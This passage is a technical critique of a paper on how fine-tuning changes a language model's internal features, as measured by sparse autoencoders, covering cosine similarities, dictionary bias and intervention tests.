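| GSM8K | 0.996, 0.894 | 0.993, 0.909 | 0.968, 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998, 0.898 | 0.996, 0.883 | 0.980, 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999, 0.949 | 0.995, 0.957 | 0.976, 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557.) Chopra concludes that fine-tuning leaves the geometry of the activations largely intact but substantially changes the underlying features.

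The raw similarities are weaker evidence of stability than they look. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.96, their difference is 28% as long as either one. The raw activations also include their common mean, which can keep the cosine high even when the rest changes a lot. The SAE subtracts a fixed vector before encoding, which may remove some of the mean, so part of the gap between 0.960 and 0.557 could come from centring alone. Calculating the cosine of the centred activations would test this.

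#### Does the original model's dictionary exaggerate the change?

Chopra argues correctly that because the SAE is frozen, any change in its codes must come from the model. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), which studies image generators edited to remove a concept, uses dictionaries trained only on the original model for the same reason. But the size of the change in the codes may not match the size of the change in the features.

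The codes can exaggerate small changes because each entry has a threshold. If an entry's threshold is 1 and its input falls from 1.05 to 0.95, the entry falls from 1.05 to 0. If the codes before and after each had 100 equal nonzero entries and shared 56 of them, their cosine would be 0.56, even if all 44 lost entries had been barely above their thresholds.

The problem may also lie in the encoder. In experiments on synthetic data, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) kept each learned dictionary fixed and refitted the codes for each input. When the dictionary was accurate, this recovered the true codes much better than the encoder did, so an encoder can miss information that its dictionary could express. An encoder trained only on the original model might miss more of this information after fine-tuning.

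A frozen dictionary can also understate change. If fine-tuning creates a feature that the dictionary lacks, the SAE will either omit it from the reconstruction or spread it over unrelated entries.

In Chopra's results, the codes seem to reflect more than the size of the change in raw activations. At layer 22, the safety task changed the raw activations slightly less than tool calling did but changed the codes far more. This is weak evidence, however, because the two tasks used different test examples and tool calling had only 13.

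By itself, the fall to 0.557 shows that the codes changed but not what fraction of the features did. Three more measurements would help. The SAE's reconstruction error on the original and fine-tuned models would show whether the dictionary still fits. The drop in code similarity after a random change of the same size would provide a comparison, preferably with the random change built from differences between real activations, as in Minder and colleagues' baseline. Repeating the comparison with an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model would show how much the choice of dictionary matters.

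#### Counting the features that change

Chopra also took the principal components of the centred differences between the two models' activations. For MultiNLI, the leading component accounted for 79% of the variance at layer 7 and 33% at layer 22. If these are shares of the total variance, the PR of the differences is at most 1.6 at layer 7 and 9.4 at layer 22.

The paper claims that safety training disrupts early layers most, but the similarities in its table suggest the opposite. The safety task changed layer 22 much more than layer 7, as the other tasks did. The claim is based on counts of changed features. The paper lists 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 for the safety task, while no other task has more at layer 7. But the method picks out unusual principal components and lists the ten most affected features for each, so these counts are always ten times the number of components.

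#### Dictionaries for both models

Training a dictionary on both models avoids favouring the original. A crosscoder, a variant of the SAE, learns both shared features and features found in only one model. Another method, stage-wise diffing, continues training the original model's SAE on the fine-tuned model and tracks which entries change. Minder and colleagues note that earlier work with crosscoders had methodological problems that needed correcting, so an entry that appears in only one model still needs checking.

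Joint training doesn't remove the bias towards high variance either. SAEs usually minimise squared reconstruction error, and Lampinen and colleagues point out that this favours features with more variance. A dictionary could leave out the decisive direction in the 0.1% example and still explain 99.9% of the variance. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that squared error doesn't directly measure whether a property remains predictable from the reconstruction. Running the same probe on the original activations and the reconstruction would show what the dictionary had lost.

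According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, further evaluation is also needed before active SAE entries can be treated as the model's own features. For a feature that seems to have appeared in fine-tuning, the best evidence would again come from an intervention on held-out prompts. The experiment would remove the feature's direction from the fine-tuned model's activations, add it to the base model's activations, and repeat both steps with a control direction of similar variance. If removing the direction weakened the new behaviour, adding it produced that behaviour, and the control did neither, fine-tuning would very probably have changed a feature the model uses.
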